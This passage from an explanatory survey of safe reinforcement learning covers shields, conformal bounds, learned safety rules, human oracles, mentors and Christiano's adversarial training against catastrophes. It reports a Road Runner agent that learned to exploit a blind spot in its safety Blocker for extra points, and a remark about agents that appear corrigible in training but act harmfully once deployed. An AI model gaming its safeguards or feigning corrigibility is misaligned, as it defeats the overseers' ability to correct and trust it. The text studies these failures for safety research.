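The guarantee is also weaker than a shield's. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in a finite system, training almost surely converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that small changes can't improve. The proof requires learning rates that make the estimates of reward and cost change fastest, then the policy, then $p(s)$, then the Lagrange multiplier. The proof gives no upper limit on the policy's risk and doesn't limit violations during training, which they leave for future work.

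Their training rule also discounts the estimate at each step to ensure it converges, so the estimate undercounts late failures, as a discounted cost limit does.

Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO in simulated robot tasks with up to 76 observed variables, many more than a method that divides the states into a grid can handle. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of all the safety methods. In PointButton, where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, an earlier method called RCRL earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. When they made the learning rate for $p(s)$ much higher or lower, the policy became too cautious and earned less, so the learning rates matter in practice as well as in the proof.

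### Putting a number on the safety of a trained policy

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, do provide a lower bound on a policy's probability of staying safe, without knowing the dynamics. Their method, ReCORS, uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's past errors into a margin for its future ones. To check a policy over $K$ steps:

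1. Learn a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Run the policy from random starting states and record how far the real states stray from the predictions.
3. Choose margins wide enough that a new run stays within them with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 10%, they must contain about 90% of the recorded runs.
4. Draw $N$ new starting states and predict a run from each. Count a start as verified if no unsafe state lies within the margins at any step.

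If $V$ is the number of verified starts, the theorem gives

$$\Pr(\text{safe for } K \text{ steps})\ \ge\ \Big(\frac VN-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

The square root allows for the chance that the $N$ starts are unusually easy, and $\delta$ is the probability that this allowance is too small. The factor $1-\alpha$ accounts for runs that leave the margins. The theorem assumes 90% coverage from *every* starting state, while ordinary conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. The stronger assumption makes little difference if nearly all the starts pass, because subtracting $\alpha$ from the verified share gives almost the same result without it.

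Ma and colleagues used 1,000 runs to set the margins and 2,000 new starts for verification, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the bound is only

$$(1-0.030)\times0.9\times0.95\approx0.83.$$

These settings therefore can't confirm a 5% risk budget, however safe the policy is. With $\alpha=\delta=0.01$, about 2,800 starts would be enough if they all passed, but the margins would then have to cover 99% of runs, which would make them more likely to touch an unsafe state.

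The time horizon is limited too. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, ReCORS produced policies with strong guarantees for at least 50 steps, while none of the competing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. Each step is 0.05 seconds, so ReCORS extended the guarantee from 1 second to 2.5. In much longer tests, the ReCORS policies rarely broke the safety constraints, but the formula doesn't cover those periods.

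In two drone tasks, policies from RESPO, one of the competing methods, had strong guarantees for about as long as those from ReCORS, but only because the drone had learned to stay roughly where it was, which earned it almost no reward.

The bound applies to one policy and one distribution of starting states. If the policy changes, the model's errors may change too, so the tester has to run the new policy to set new margins. ReCORS therefore has the circularity that a shield with a known model avoids.

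### Rules that depend on the past

A safety rule can depend on information that the ordinary state leaves out, such as a budget or the valve timer in the water tank. The same fix works for other rules that depend on the past.

Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from a grid world based on the game Minecraft. The agent must not touch lava unless it has collected wood and then visited a workbench, where it could build a bridge. A small machine with four memory states can enforce this rule:

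| Memory | Event | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | collects wood | has wood |
| has wood | visits workbench | ready to cross |
| nothing yet, or has wood | touches lava | rule broken |
| ready to cross | touches lava | ready to cross |

Once the memory is part of the state, "rule broken" is an ordinary unsafe state, and every method for avoiding unsafe states applies. With four memory states, a grid of 400 squares becomes a system of at most 1,600 states. The number of memory states grows quickly for more complicated rules. For example, remembering whether each of 20 separate events has happened takes about a million.

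Omi and colleagues write these machines by hand and train the agent under a series of them. They penalise the agent for breaking a rule instead of blocking the action, so violations remain possible. They report that their agent came close to the minimum number of violations, while the methods they compared against did not.

A designer may recognise unsafe behaviour but be unable to write a rule that defines it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) learn such rules from runs labelled "safe" or "unsafe". They train a recurrent neural network, which processes a run one step at a time and keeps a summary $h_t$ of the steps so far. At each step, it estimates the probability that the latest action is safe given the state and the summary. The product of these estimates is the probability that the whole run is safe, so one very low estimate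 can mark the run as unsafe.

The policy takes both the state and the summary as input. In one task, an agent earns reward by moving in a circle but may spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safety zone. An agent that has been outside for three of those steps has used its full allowance, while another at the same position that has stayed inside can still leave. A policy given only the current position has to treat both agents the same way.

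For each task, Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 runs from an agent learning without a safety constraint, and a program labelled them using a rule hidden from the learner. The network classified 97–99% of runs correctly. They then trained a policy to keep at least 90% of its runs safe, a risk budget of 10%. The policies learned to comply, as judged by the hidden rule rather than the network, and still earned good rewards. Policies without access to the summary did worse in three of the robot tasks, including the circle task with a car, but did reasonably well in most of the others, perhaps because the current state often contains information about what happened before.

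To impose the 90% target, they constrained the average logarithm of the probability that a run is safe, which is stricter than constraining the average probability. If half the runs have a probability of 1 and half have 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.75, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 0.71. When they used the ordinary average to set the penalty for unsafe behaviour, the agent missed the target in every task in their main experiments.

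The learned summary may not keep everything the rule needs. If it leaves something out, the policy has the same problem as the robot in the fog. A handwritten machine can have the same fault, but its designer can at least list the memory states and check what each one leaves out.

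## Who says which actions are safe, and on what data?

Low and Kumar could train their network because a program that already contained the rule labelled the runs. A designer with such a program would not need to learn the rule. Usually the labels have to come from accidents or from people who recognise a dangerous action when they see one.

The obvious approach is to train a classifier on state-action pairs labelled safe or unsafe, and let the agent take any action the classifier marks as safe. The resulting set of permitted actions doesn't depend explicitly on a policy, but the classifier is an ordinary supervised learner trained on states that some earlier policy visited.

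For instance, if policy A collects the data at the pond, the data cover only Depot, where both actions are safe. A classifier that permits every action in every state then fits the data perfectly, and an agent that relies on it can walk onto the ice. The constraint again depends on the policy, because the policy determines which states the data cover.

Labelers also have to reject any action that makes a later fall unavoidable. A labeler who objects only to the last action before a fall will approve "forward" at Edge, so the permitted set won't be closed.

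### A person who watches, then a network that takes over

In 2017, William Saunders, Girish Sastry and colleagues tested a scheme called human intervention reinforcement learning. At the start of training, a person checks each action the agent proposes and blocks the catastrophic ones. A second network, the Blocker, learns to imitate these decisions. Once it imitates them well enough, it replaces the person and acts as a shield for the rest of training.

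The person eventually has to stop supervising because of the labour involved. An agent can need 100 million frames to learn a simple Atari game, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching every frame would take a person more than a year.

They tried the scheme on three Atari games. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. They compared it with an agent that nobody blocked but that received a large penalty for each catastrophe. The penalized agent did not reliably avoid catastrophes, in Pong because it forgot what it had learned about them.

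The scheme worked less well in Road Runner, a game in which the player is a bird chased by a coyote. The researchers counted any death on Level 1 as a catastrophe. The scheme cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still 100 deaths per million frames.

The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it could then repeat part of Level 1, where it scored more than on Level 2. The Blocker had learned to recognise the ways of dying that came up early in training. More than 10 million frames later, the agent happened to move to the top-right corner of the screen and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker did not block it, because its training data contained nothing like this, and the agent learned to repeat the behaviour for the extra points.

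A shift in the data caused by the agent's own policy is worse than an ordinary one, because an agent that gains from a classifier's error will keep returning to it, even if the classifier is wrong about only one state-action pair in a million. The person who labels actions as safe could resume labeling whenever the agent reaches unfamiliar states, but that requires a detector that never mistakes a new state for a familiar one.

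### Acting only where every remaining rule agrees

A learner can also ask whether an action is safe instead of guessing. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proposes an algorithm called SABRE that can, between episodes, ask an *oracle*, such as a robot's owner, whether an action in a particular state is safe. The oracle answers yes or no. SABRE can ask only about states the agent has already observed, since a state may be a camera image that nobody could have produced in advance.

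SABRE starts with a class of candidate rules, each marking every state-action pair as safe or unsafe. It also needs one policy that the designer knows to be safe, such as standing still. After each batch of answers, it discards the rules that contradict them. The agent may take an action only if all the remaining rules mark it as safe. The states where the remaining rules disagree about some action form the *region of disagreement*.

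For example, suppose the pond lies ten paces from Depot and every candidate rule has the form "stepping forward is safe until you are $k$ paces from Depot, and unsafe from there on". Standing still and going back are always safe. At Depot, the robot asks whether stepping forward is safe, and the answer is "safe". It can now walk one pace and ask again. At nine paces the answer is "unsafe", which leaves only the rule with $k=9$, so the robot has learned the rule from ten labels without touching the ice.

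The labels still come from states that the agent's own policies visited. Unlike with the Blocker, the agent reaches a new state only through actions it already knows to be safe, and it asks about the next action before taking it.

The full algorithm has two nested loops:

1. Find the policies that all the remaining rules certify as safe.
2. Ignore the real reward. Within this set of policies, train the agent to visit the region of disagreement.
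3. Run the agent for a batch of episodes and ask the oracle about every disputed action in the states it reached.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then go back to step 1 with the new labels.
5. After enough rounds, train the agent on the real reward within the certified set.

Step 2 matters because an agent that only pursued reward, and asked whenever it got stuck, might seldom visit the states that would settle the disagreement. Bennett and colleagues could not guarantee how fast such an agent learns. The agent then returns to step 1 because new labels let it reach new states. On the path to the pond, each return lets the robot go one pace further. If an episode has $H$ steps, $H$ rounds are enough.

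Let $U$ be the highest probability with which any truly safe policy would enter the region of disagreement during an episode. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, this caution means that the best certified policy earns at most $H\,U$ less than the best safe policy. The disagreement matters only in episodes that reach the region, and the total reward in an episode of $H$ steps is at most $H$. With five steps and $U=1\%$, the loss is at most 0.05.

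Bennett and colleagues prove that SABRE never takes an unsafe action during training and always returns a safe policy. Both statements hold with certainty, provided that the true rule is in the class, the oracle is never wrong, and the initial policy really is safe. With high probability, the returned policy is also within $\epsilon$ of the best safe policy. This part of the theorem needs three more assumptions:

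- The underlying learning algorithm can optimise any reward in the environment.
- A limited number of policies between them cover the states that safe policies visit.
- Rules that are almost right don't disagree with one another over a large share of those states.

The number of episodes grows at least in proportion to $H^4/\epsilon$, but the number of labels grows only like $H^2\log(1/\epsilon)$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes at least ten times as many episodes but only about twice as many labels.

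The SABRE experiment used an artificial environment with 21 hidden states, four actions and episodes of five steps. The agent could follow a path with high rewards where it would learn little about safety, or one with low rewards where it would learn about safety faster. SABRE took the low-reward path first and switched to a nearly optimal policy towards the end of its 7,000 episodes. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the pairs it encountered and took no unsafe actions in five repetitions. PPO, without any safety constraint, reached a similar reward after many unsafe actions. The result shows that the algorithm behaves as the theorem predicts when its conditions hold, which was the experiment's only aim.

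Bennett and colleagues call the assumption about the class of rules a major limitation. If none of the remaining rules is true, an action they all mark as safe may still be unsafe. Suppose the path also has a hole two paces from Depot, which none of the candidate rules allows for. One day the robot starts five paces out, and the oracle correctly approves a step forward there. Every remaining rule then marks all the earlier steps as safe. The next time the robot starts at Depot, it walks into the hole without asking the oracle.

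A larger class makes this less likely, but more rules remain consistent with each answer, so the agent has to ask more often. Yes-or-no answers make this worse because they don't show how close the robot was to the limit, as a reading of the ice's thickness would. If one spot is labeled "safe" and another "unsafe", the agent still doesn't know which spots between them are safe.

### Labels from accidents and from imagined runs

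If nobody can label actions in advance, the agent can at least avoid repeating its mistakes. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) keeps a table of every state-action pair that has led to a catastrophe and blocks those pairs. Several agents can share one table, so after one car in a fleet makes a mistake, no other car will repeat it. As long as the entries are correct, the table never blocks a safe action.

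In a small grid with lava, agents with such a table made fewer catastrophic mistakes and earned more reward than agents trained with PPO, CPO and two other safe learning methods. The advantage was clearest when several agents shared their experience or when their goals changed.

The method assumes that states are discrete, that the catastrophic pairs fit in memory, and that the agent learns which action was to blame. At the pond, the table must record "forward" at Edge, not the action on Ice just before the fall. The paper suggests that an investigation could identify this action, as happens after plane crashes. Even then, each entry requires one accident, and if states are continuous, the same state practically never recurs, so the table is useless.

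Learning from imagined accidents does less harm than learning from real ones. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST, in which a model of the environment generates hypothetical runs. A person assigns a reward to each transition in these runs, and a neural network learns to predict the rewards. The agent enters the real environment only once the person is satisfied with the network's predictions.

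ReQueST searches for four kinds of run:

- runs whose reward is most uncertain, because a label is most informative there;
- runs with a high predicted reward, which may turn out to be exploits like the one in Road Runner;
- runs with a low predicted reward, which are likely to include unsafe states;
- runs unlike any that the person has seen so far.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a plane without entering a trap. It started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during testing. In training, the agent reached the goal without going near the trap, so methods that collected data by running the agent never learned about the trap. ReQueST included the trap in its imagined runs, and its crash rate in testing fell to zero. It also outperformed the other methods at an image-based car racing game. Simulated users did the labelling in both tasks,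 so the experiments don't show how well real people would judge imagined runs.

This approach still depends on earlier policies, because someone has to train its model of the environment on random runs or safe demonstrations. If those runs stop at Edge, the model has to extrapolate to the ice. It may generate a run in which the robot glides across, and a person who sees only that run would have no reason to rate it poorly.

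### The better the policy, the fewer the examples

An agent that learns well from its own accidents then has fewer accidents to learn from. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *safety paradox*. When an agent earns more reward, it gets more examples of success, which help it improve further. But as it becomes safer, it gets fewer examples that show where the danger begins, so its estimate of the boundary gets worse and it may start to cross it again. Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem when their network forgot the penalties for states that the agent had stopped visiting.

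Yang and colleagues measure danger with the function

$$F^{\pi}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation when the agent follows policy $\pi$ from state $x$. It is 0 if a violation never happens and close to 1 if one is imminent. The simplest way to estimate it is to run the policy $K$ times from $x$ and average $\gamma^N$. If the policy is certain to violate the constraint eventually, and $N$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then the expected relative error of the estimate $\hat F$ satisfies

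$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat F-F}{F}\right|\ \le\ \frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

A safer policy takes longer to fail, so $\mu$ rises and $\gamma^\mu$ shrinks. If $\sigma$ rises too, both terms grow. More runs reduce only the first term.

The bound is very loose, as a simple case shows. Suppose the agent has the same chance of falling at every step, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $K=100$. The exact error is then easy to calculate, and the last column gives its root mean square:

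| Chance of a fall per step | Average steps until a fall | Bound on relative error | Actual relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 283% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 230 million % | 22% |

So the estimate does get worse as the policy gets safer, though much more slowly than the bound does.

A rising upper bound doesn't prove that the error rises. Yang and colleagues also prove that $\sigma$ is larger for a safer policy in states some way from danger, but they assume that each step has at least a 50% chance of bringing the agent closer to a violation. That assumption fits a robot drifting towards the ice better than one that has almost learned to stay away. The evidence for the paradox therefore comes mainly from their measurements.

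Their remedy is to train a second policy that tries to violate the constraint. It must stay close to the main policy in KL divergence, so that it finds dangers near the states the main policy visits. When more than 95% of recent states count as feasible, the second policy collects half of the data, and the total amount stays the same.

The extra accidents would make the main policy look more dangerous than it is, so the method reweights the data. If the main policy was half as likely as the second to choose the actions that led to a state, data from that state get half the weight. This is an approximation because it ignores other routes to the state.

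Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium. On average, it had the lowest violation rate of the nine algorithms they compared, and its reward was close to the highest. When they removed the second policy, the share of violating data fell below 1% in nearly all the tasks, and the algorithm still had bursts of violations at the end of training. With the second policy, the share was about ten times higher in most tasks, and violations stayed close to zero. The errors in the estimates of $F$ were also clearly smaller with the second policy in the four tasks where they examined them.

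The estimates can still miss late failures. A network's output is almost never exactly zero, so the method treats any value up to 0.1 as safe. Discounting gives late failures less weight, as it does with a cost limit, so the policy in the bottom row of the table passes with $F=0.09$, although it is certain to fall eventually. The threshold makes sense only if all violations happen soon.

Yang and colleagues say the remedy is for simulators, because it deliberately causes accidents. SABRE instead avoids the paradox by using an oracle that can mark an action as unsafe without anyone taking it, and by keeping every label.

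### Learning from what an advisor does

An expert who can't describe the boundary may still know how to stay on the safe side of it. Without some help of this kind, an agent that gets only one attempt can't learn safely. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates this with two environments. In one, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action $b$ leads to a *trap*, a state with no reward and no way out. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in will do badly in at least one of them, whatever rule it uses to choose.

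In Kosoy's setting, the agent can pass any decision to an advisor. The advisor acts, and the agent sees both the action and its result. The advisor must be *sane*, which means two things in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run.
- The advisor takes the best long-term action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each combines a guess about the environment with a guess about how the advisor behaves in it, and the advisor must be sane in each. The agent may take an action itself only if the advisor would sometimes take it under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. Any action the agent takes itself is therefore safe under all the remaining hypotheses, including the true one.

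Suppose two planks cross a stream and one of them is rotten. Under one hypothesis, the left plank is rotten and the advisor always goes right. Under the other, the right plank is rotten and the advisor always goes left. Neither plank passes the test, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor goes right, which rules out the second hypothesis. The agent now knows that the left plank is rotten, although nobody stepped on it or labelled it, and can cross by itself from then on.

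The agent can also do better than its advisor. If the advisor takes a slow safe route 95% of the time and a fast safe route 5% of the time, the agent can treat both as safe and always take the fast one. To choose between safe options, it picks a hypothesis at random, with probability given by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again.

To limit the number of delegations, the agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. It may occasionally drop the true one, so the guarantee holds only on average. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss relative to the best possible policy, scaled so that its maximum is 1, shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes 10,000 times longer, the agent needs only about ten times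 as many delegations, and its loss falls to about a tenth.

These rates leave out the effect of the number of hypotheses, $N$. The bound on the loss grows slightly faster than $N^{3/2}$, so doubling $N$ almost triples the bound. A list of hypotheses that included a household robot's true environment would be enormous. The proof also covers only finitely many states and actions.

### Would the advisor stay sane?

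The requirement that the advisor be sane in every state is stronger than it looks, because our evidence that a person acts sensibly comes from the situations they normally get into. An AI may bring about other situations and then ask for help with them. Suppose it is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and asks an advisor who doesn't understand reactors what to do next. The advisor was sane before the AI started building, but now can't tell which actions are safe.

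Something similar can happen even if the AI does exactly what the advisor would have done. Someone carrying out a plan remembers what the last few steps were for. If the AI took those steps instead, the advisor sees only their results and may be unable to continue the plan sensibly.

One proposed remedy is for whoever is acting to write down their reasons in a diary. If the advisor would never start on a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, then an AI limited to the advisor's possible actions wouldn't either. The diary deals with the lost memory better than with the reactor, because the AI still has to write an explanation of the reactor that the advisor can follow and check. This is much of what people mean when they ask for transparent AI.

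Kosoy's agent is particularly likely to end up in unfamiliar situations because it combines actions the advisor takes only rarely. Suppose the advisor takes each of 20 successive actions with a probability of 5%. The agent may take all 20, but the advisor alone would do so about once in $10^{26}$ attempts. Each action is one the advisor might take, but nobody has seen how the advisor acts in the resulting state.

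### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list of hypotheses with an assumption about similarity. At each step $t$, the agent sees an input $x$ of $n$ numbers and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability that action $y$ avoids a catastrophe at that step, given no earlier catastrophe. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in reality we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

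The agent's chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of its payoffs. *Regret* is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Learning theorists usually require only that the average loss per step go to zero, which is too weak here because small risks add up over many steps. Plaut and colleagues require both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero as $T$ grows.

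Their similarity assumption, *local generalisation*, is

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\ \le\ L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. If the mentor demonstrated an action for input $x'$, the agent can use it for a nearby input $x$, and the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between them.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. For example, the inputs from 0 to 1 might be divided into 10,000 equal sections, with a coin toss deciding which of two actions is right in each. The wrong action's risk of catastrophe rises from zero at the ends of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, the most that local generalisation with $L=1$ allows. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million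 steps, it gets no answer for at least 90% of the sections and has to guess there. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so if half the guesses are wrong, the agent's chance of surviving all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

The example works because the right action in one section reveals nothing about the next. The mentor's policy therefore has to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, without catastrophes. Their algorithm then does two things:

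- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random moments it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of the policies that got the answer wrong. Otherwise it picks a policy at random according to the weights.
- Before it acts on that policy's choice, it looks for an earlier input where the mentor took the same action. If none is close enough, it asks.

The weights keep mistakes rare and the similarity check keeps each one small. The algorithm doesn't need to know $L$.

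With two actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is how many numbers describe the input. Over a million steps, the agent asks on 10% of them if $n = 1$ and on 72% if $n = 10$. With $n = 10$, getting down to 10% would take $10^{42}$ steps. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but for a robot with a camera this could take a very long time.

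The bound on regret also grows in proportion to $L$. If a dusting of snow makes the ice look almost like the path, the input hardly changes but the risk jumps, so $L$ has to be huge. Plaut and colleagues point out that the inputs can be any description of the situation in which similar inputs carry similar risks. They suggest that a detector of unfamiliar inputs could measure distance. The guarantee would then depend on whether the detector can tell snow on ice from snow on the path.

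In this first model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs. If the robot is already on the ice, it is compared with a mentor who is also on the ice and would fall as well. The model counts going forward at Edge as a mistake only if the payoff for "forward" there already includes the later fall.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, remove this weakness. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let each one's actions determine the states it visits, and compare their total rewards. If a robot falls early, this comparison counts all the reward the mentor earns afterward against it. They prove that any algorithm with the general guarantee against catastrophe also, unchanged, gets nearly the mentor's reward per step in the long run. The result holds with infinitely many states and irreversible actions,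 and without resetting the agent.

The two approaches to advice differ as follows:

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | finitely many | can be infinitely many |
| Known in advance | a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | a learnable class that includes the mentor's policy |
| The helper | always safe, sometimes optimal | any fixed policy in the class |
| When the agent asks | a remaining hypothesis suggests the action may be unsafe | the mentor has not taken this action in a similar state |
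| Reward in the long run | close to the best possible | close to the mentor's |

The last row is relevant to the objection about the reactor. Plaut and colleagues' agent imitates its mentor, so it has little reason to start a project that the mentor wouldn't, and it should mostly stay in situations that the mentor would have reached. But it isn't guaranteed to do better than the mentor. If the mentor falls through the ice on one trip in a hundred, an agent that imitates it perfectly will fall through just as often.

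## Can the constraint cover histories that may never occur?

An agent that asks a mentor for help can ask only about situations it has already reached. Paul Christiano's essay *Learning with catastrophes* (2019, first posted in 2016) drops this restriction. He defines a catastrophe as an event we aren't willing to let happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

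In his model, the agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a *transcript*, the sequence of the agent's observations and actions. An oracle can judge whether any given transcript is catastrophic. The transcript can be invented, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. During a real episode there is no time to consult the oracle, and the algorithm fails if even one real episode produces a catastrophic transcript.

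The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if two things are true:

1. The agent made a catastrophically bad decision.
2. The agent's observations were plausible, meaning that it is fair to expect the agent to cope with them.

To write this as a constraint, let a deterministic policy $\pi$ choose each action from the transcript so far, and let $o$ be the sequence of observations that nature supplies. Together they determine a transcript $\tau(\pi,o)$. Let $C$ be 1 for a catastrophic transcript and 0 for any other. The constraint is

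$$C\big(\tau(\pi,o)\big)=0\quad\text{for every sequence of observations } o.$$

This formula contains no distribution of visited states. The policy still chooses the actions in the transcript, but the constraint covers every possible response from the environment, however unlikely.

At the pond, nature can show the robot Depot, let it wait, and then show it Edge. At Edge, policy A goes forward and falls. If the oracle judges that the robot could plausibly slide from Depot to Edge, this transcript is catastrophic and A fails. If the oracle judges a slide impossible, A passes. The plausibility condition therefore determines which situations the safety requirement covers, and the designer can set it before there is a policy to test.

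The first condition deals with Ice, which prevented any policy from acting safely in every state. A transcript that starts on Ice ends in a fall, but the oracle doesn't count it because the robot never had a better option.

In the game for the water tank's shield, behaviour outside the designer's abstraction counted as a win for the controller, much as implausible observations can't count against Christiano's agent. But the tank's designer had to write down the rule and the abstraction in advance, while an oracle only has to recognise a catastrophe when shown one.

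Some histories remain uncovered. Policy A never walks at Depot, so no sequence of observations can produce a transcript in which it has just walked. This is harmless while the policy stays the same, but if an engineer changes A so that it walks, the new policy needs a new test. A closed permitted set would have covered the change.

For a weak system, the oracle can be a person who reviews transcripts. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person, so Christiano wants the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent being trained. He also wants this team to have a solution to the *informed oversight problem*, which is roughly how to judge an action when the agent may know something relevant that its overseer doesn't.

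### Searching every environment

With unlimited access to the oracle, any competent learning algorithm can be "hardened" before each real episode:

1. Run the current agent in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If one of them is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If none of them is, start the real episode.

Real rewards are never below 0, so a reward of −1 makes a catastrophe worse than anything else in the data.

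Suppose the learner has 1,000 candidate policies and drops each one that produces a catastrophic transcript. Christiano assumes that at least one policy is never catastrophic, so the learner can drop at most 999 before the loop ends. For learners in general, he bounds the number of corrections by the time the learner needs to find the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. The agent then aims to earn as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

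Step 1 is the problem. If the robot can receive ten different observations at each step, a 20-step episode has $10^{20}$ possible observation sequences. Checking a billion per second would take about 3,000 years, even if the oracle answered instantly.

The deletion procedure for closed sets avoided this explosion because it worked with states. At the pond, every history, however long, ends in one of four states, so there are only four cases to check. A transcript oracle doesn't provide such a list of cases, and it may judge two histories differently even though they end in the same state.

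Christiano suggests replacing the search with a game between the agent and an *adversary*, a second learner that plays the environment. They take turns, with the adversary choosing observations and the agent choosing actions. If the transcript is catastrophic, the adversary gets a reward of +1 and the agent gets −1. If it is harmless, the adversary gets −1. The agent starts a real episode only after it has played a set number of games in a row without a catastrophe.

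As in the supervised test, 459 clean games in a row would be good evidence that the adversary wins less than 1% of the time. But that rate covers only the situations the adversary chooses, and the real environment may produce one that the adversary never tried. Christiano hopes that a good enough adversary would make this unlikely, but he also writes that the approach has serious problems and probably can't work alone.

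### Is any policy safe whatever nature does?

The convergence argument assumes that at least one policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, however the environment behaves. In a comment on Christiano's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and the oracle judges only outcomes, then for any observation the oracle would call catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does.

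At the pond, the catastrophic observation might be a camera image taken from under the ice. In one possible environment, the robot receives this image at the first step, even if it waits at Depot. No policy can prevent that, so every policy fails and the hardening loop never ends.

Shah sees two possible solutions. The designer could limit what the environment can do, which requires some knowledge of the dynamics, as the deletion procedure does. Or the oracle could take the agent's actions into account, in which case it would probably end up judging whether those actions would *knowably* cause something bad.

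Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that the essay already takes the second approach, since the oracle sees actions as well as observations and must find a bad decision. Shah answered that the method then no longer guarantees that a catastrophe never happens, only that the agent doesn't knowingly cause one. He thought the essay should have said that the oracle must be able to distinguish catastrophes the agent knowingly causes from those it doesn't, and rmoehn agreed.

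The weaker promise has advantages. As rmoehn noted, an agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort foreseeing and preparing for disasters instead of doing its job. Blaming decisions also makes sense when every action carries some risk. If a robot on frosty ground has a one-in-a-million chance of falling even when it waits, then waiting was not a bad decision just because the robot fell. And since the oracle sees the whole transcript, it can object to a robot that crosses ten risky bridges in a row, even if each crossing alone would be acceptable.

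But the promise leaves out accidents that nobody could have foreseen, and it makes the oracle's job harder. It's easy to see that a robot is under the ice, but to decide whether it should have known better, the oracle must judge what it knew. This is especially difficult if the agent is more capable than the oracle.

Shah also wondered at first whether explicit training against catastrophes is necessary. A *corrigible* agent, roughly one that cooperates with human oversight and correction, would presumably know enough to avoid them. The researcher Wei Dai replied that without such training we might get an agent that looks corrigible on its training data but does something harmful after deployment, and Shah accepted this.

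### Guessing which cases are risky

An adversary is useful because it spends its time on dangerous cases rather than typical ones. A bandit problem shows how much time this can save. The learner has $K$ ways of acting, called *arms*. Cases $x$ come from a known distribution $p$, and arm $i$ earns a reward $R(x,i)$ between 0 and $b$ and has a probability $C(x,i)$ of causing a catastrophe. The payoff is

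$$M(x,i)=R(x,i)-\frac{C(x,i)}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the *risk tolerance*. With $\eta=10^{-6}$, one catastrophe cancels out a million units of reward. At least one arm carries no risk at all.

The learner first explores, in a simulation or with people judging the results, so catastrophes at this stage do no harm. It then has to pick an arm whose average payoff is within $\epsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If it draws its cases from $p$ and uses a standard algorithm, the number of cases it needs grows like

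$$K\Big(b+\frac1\eta\Big)^2\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

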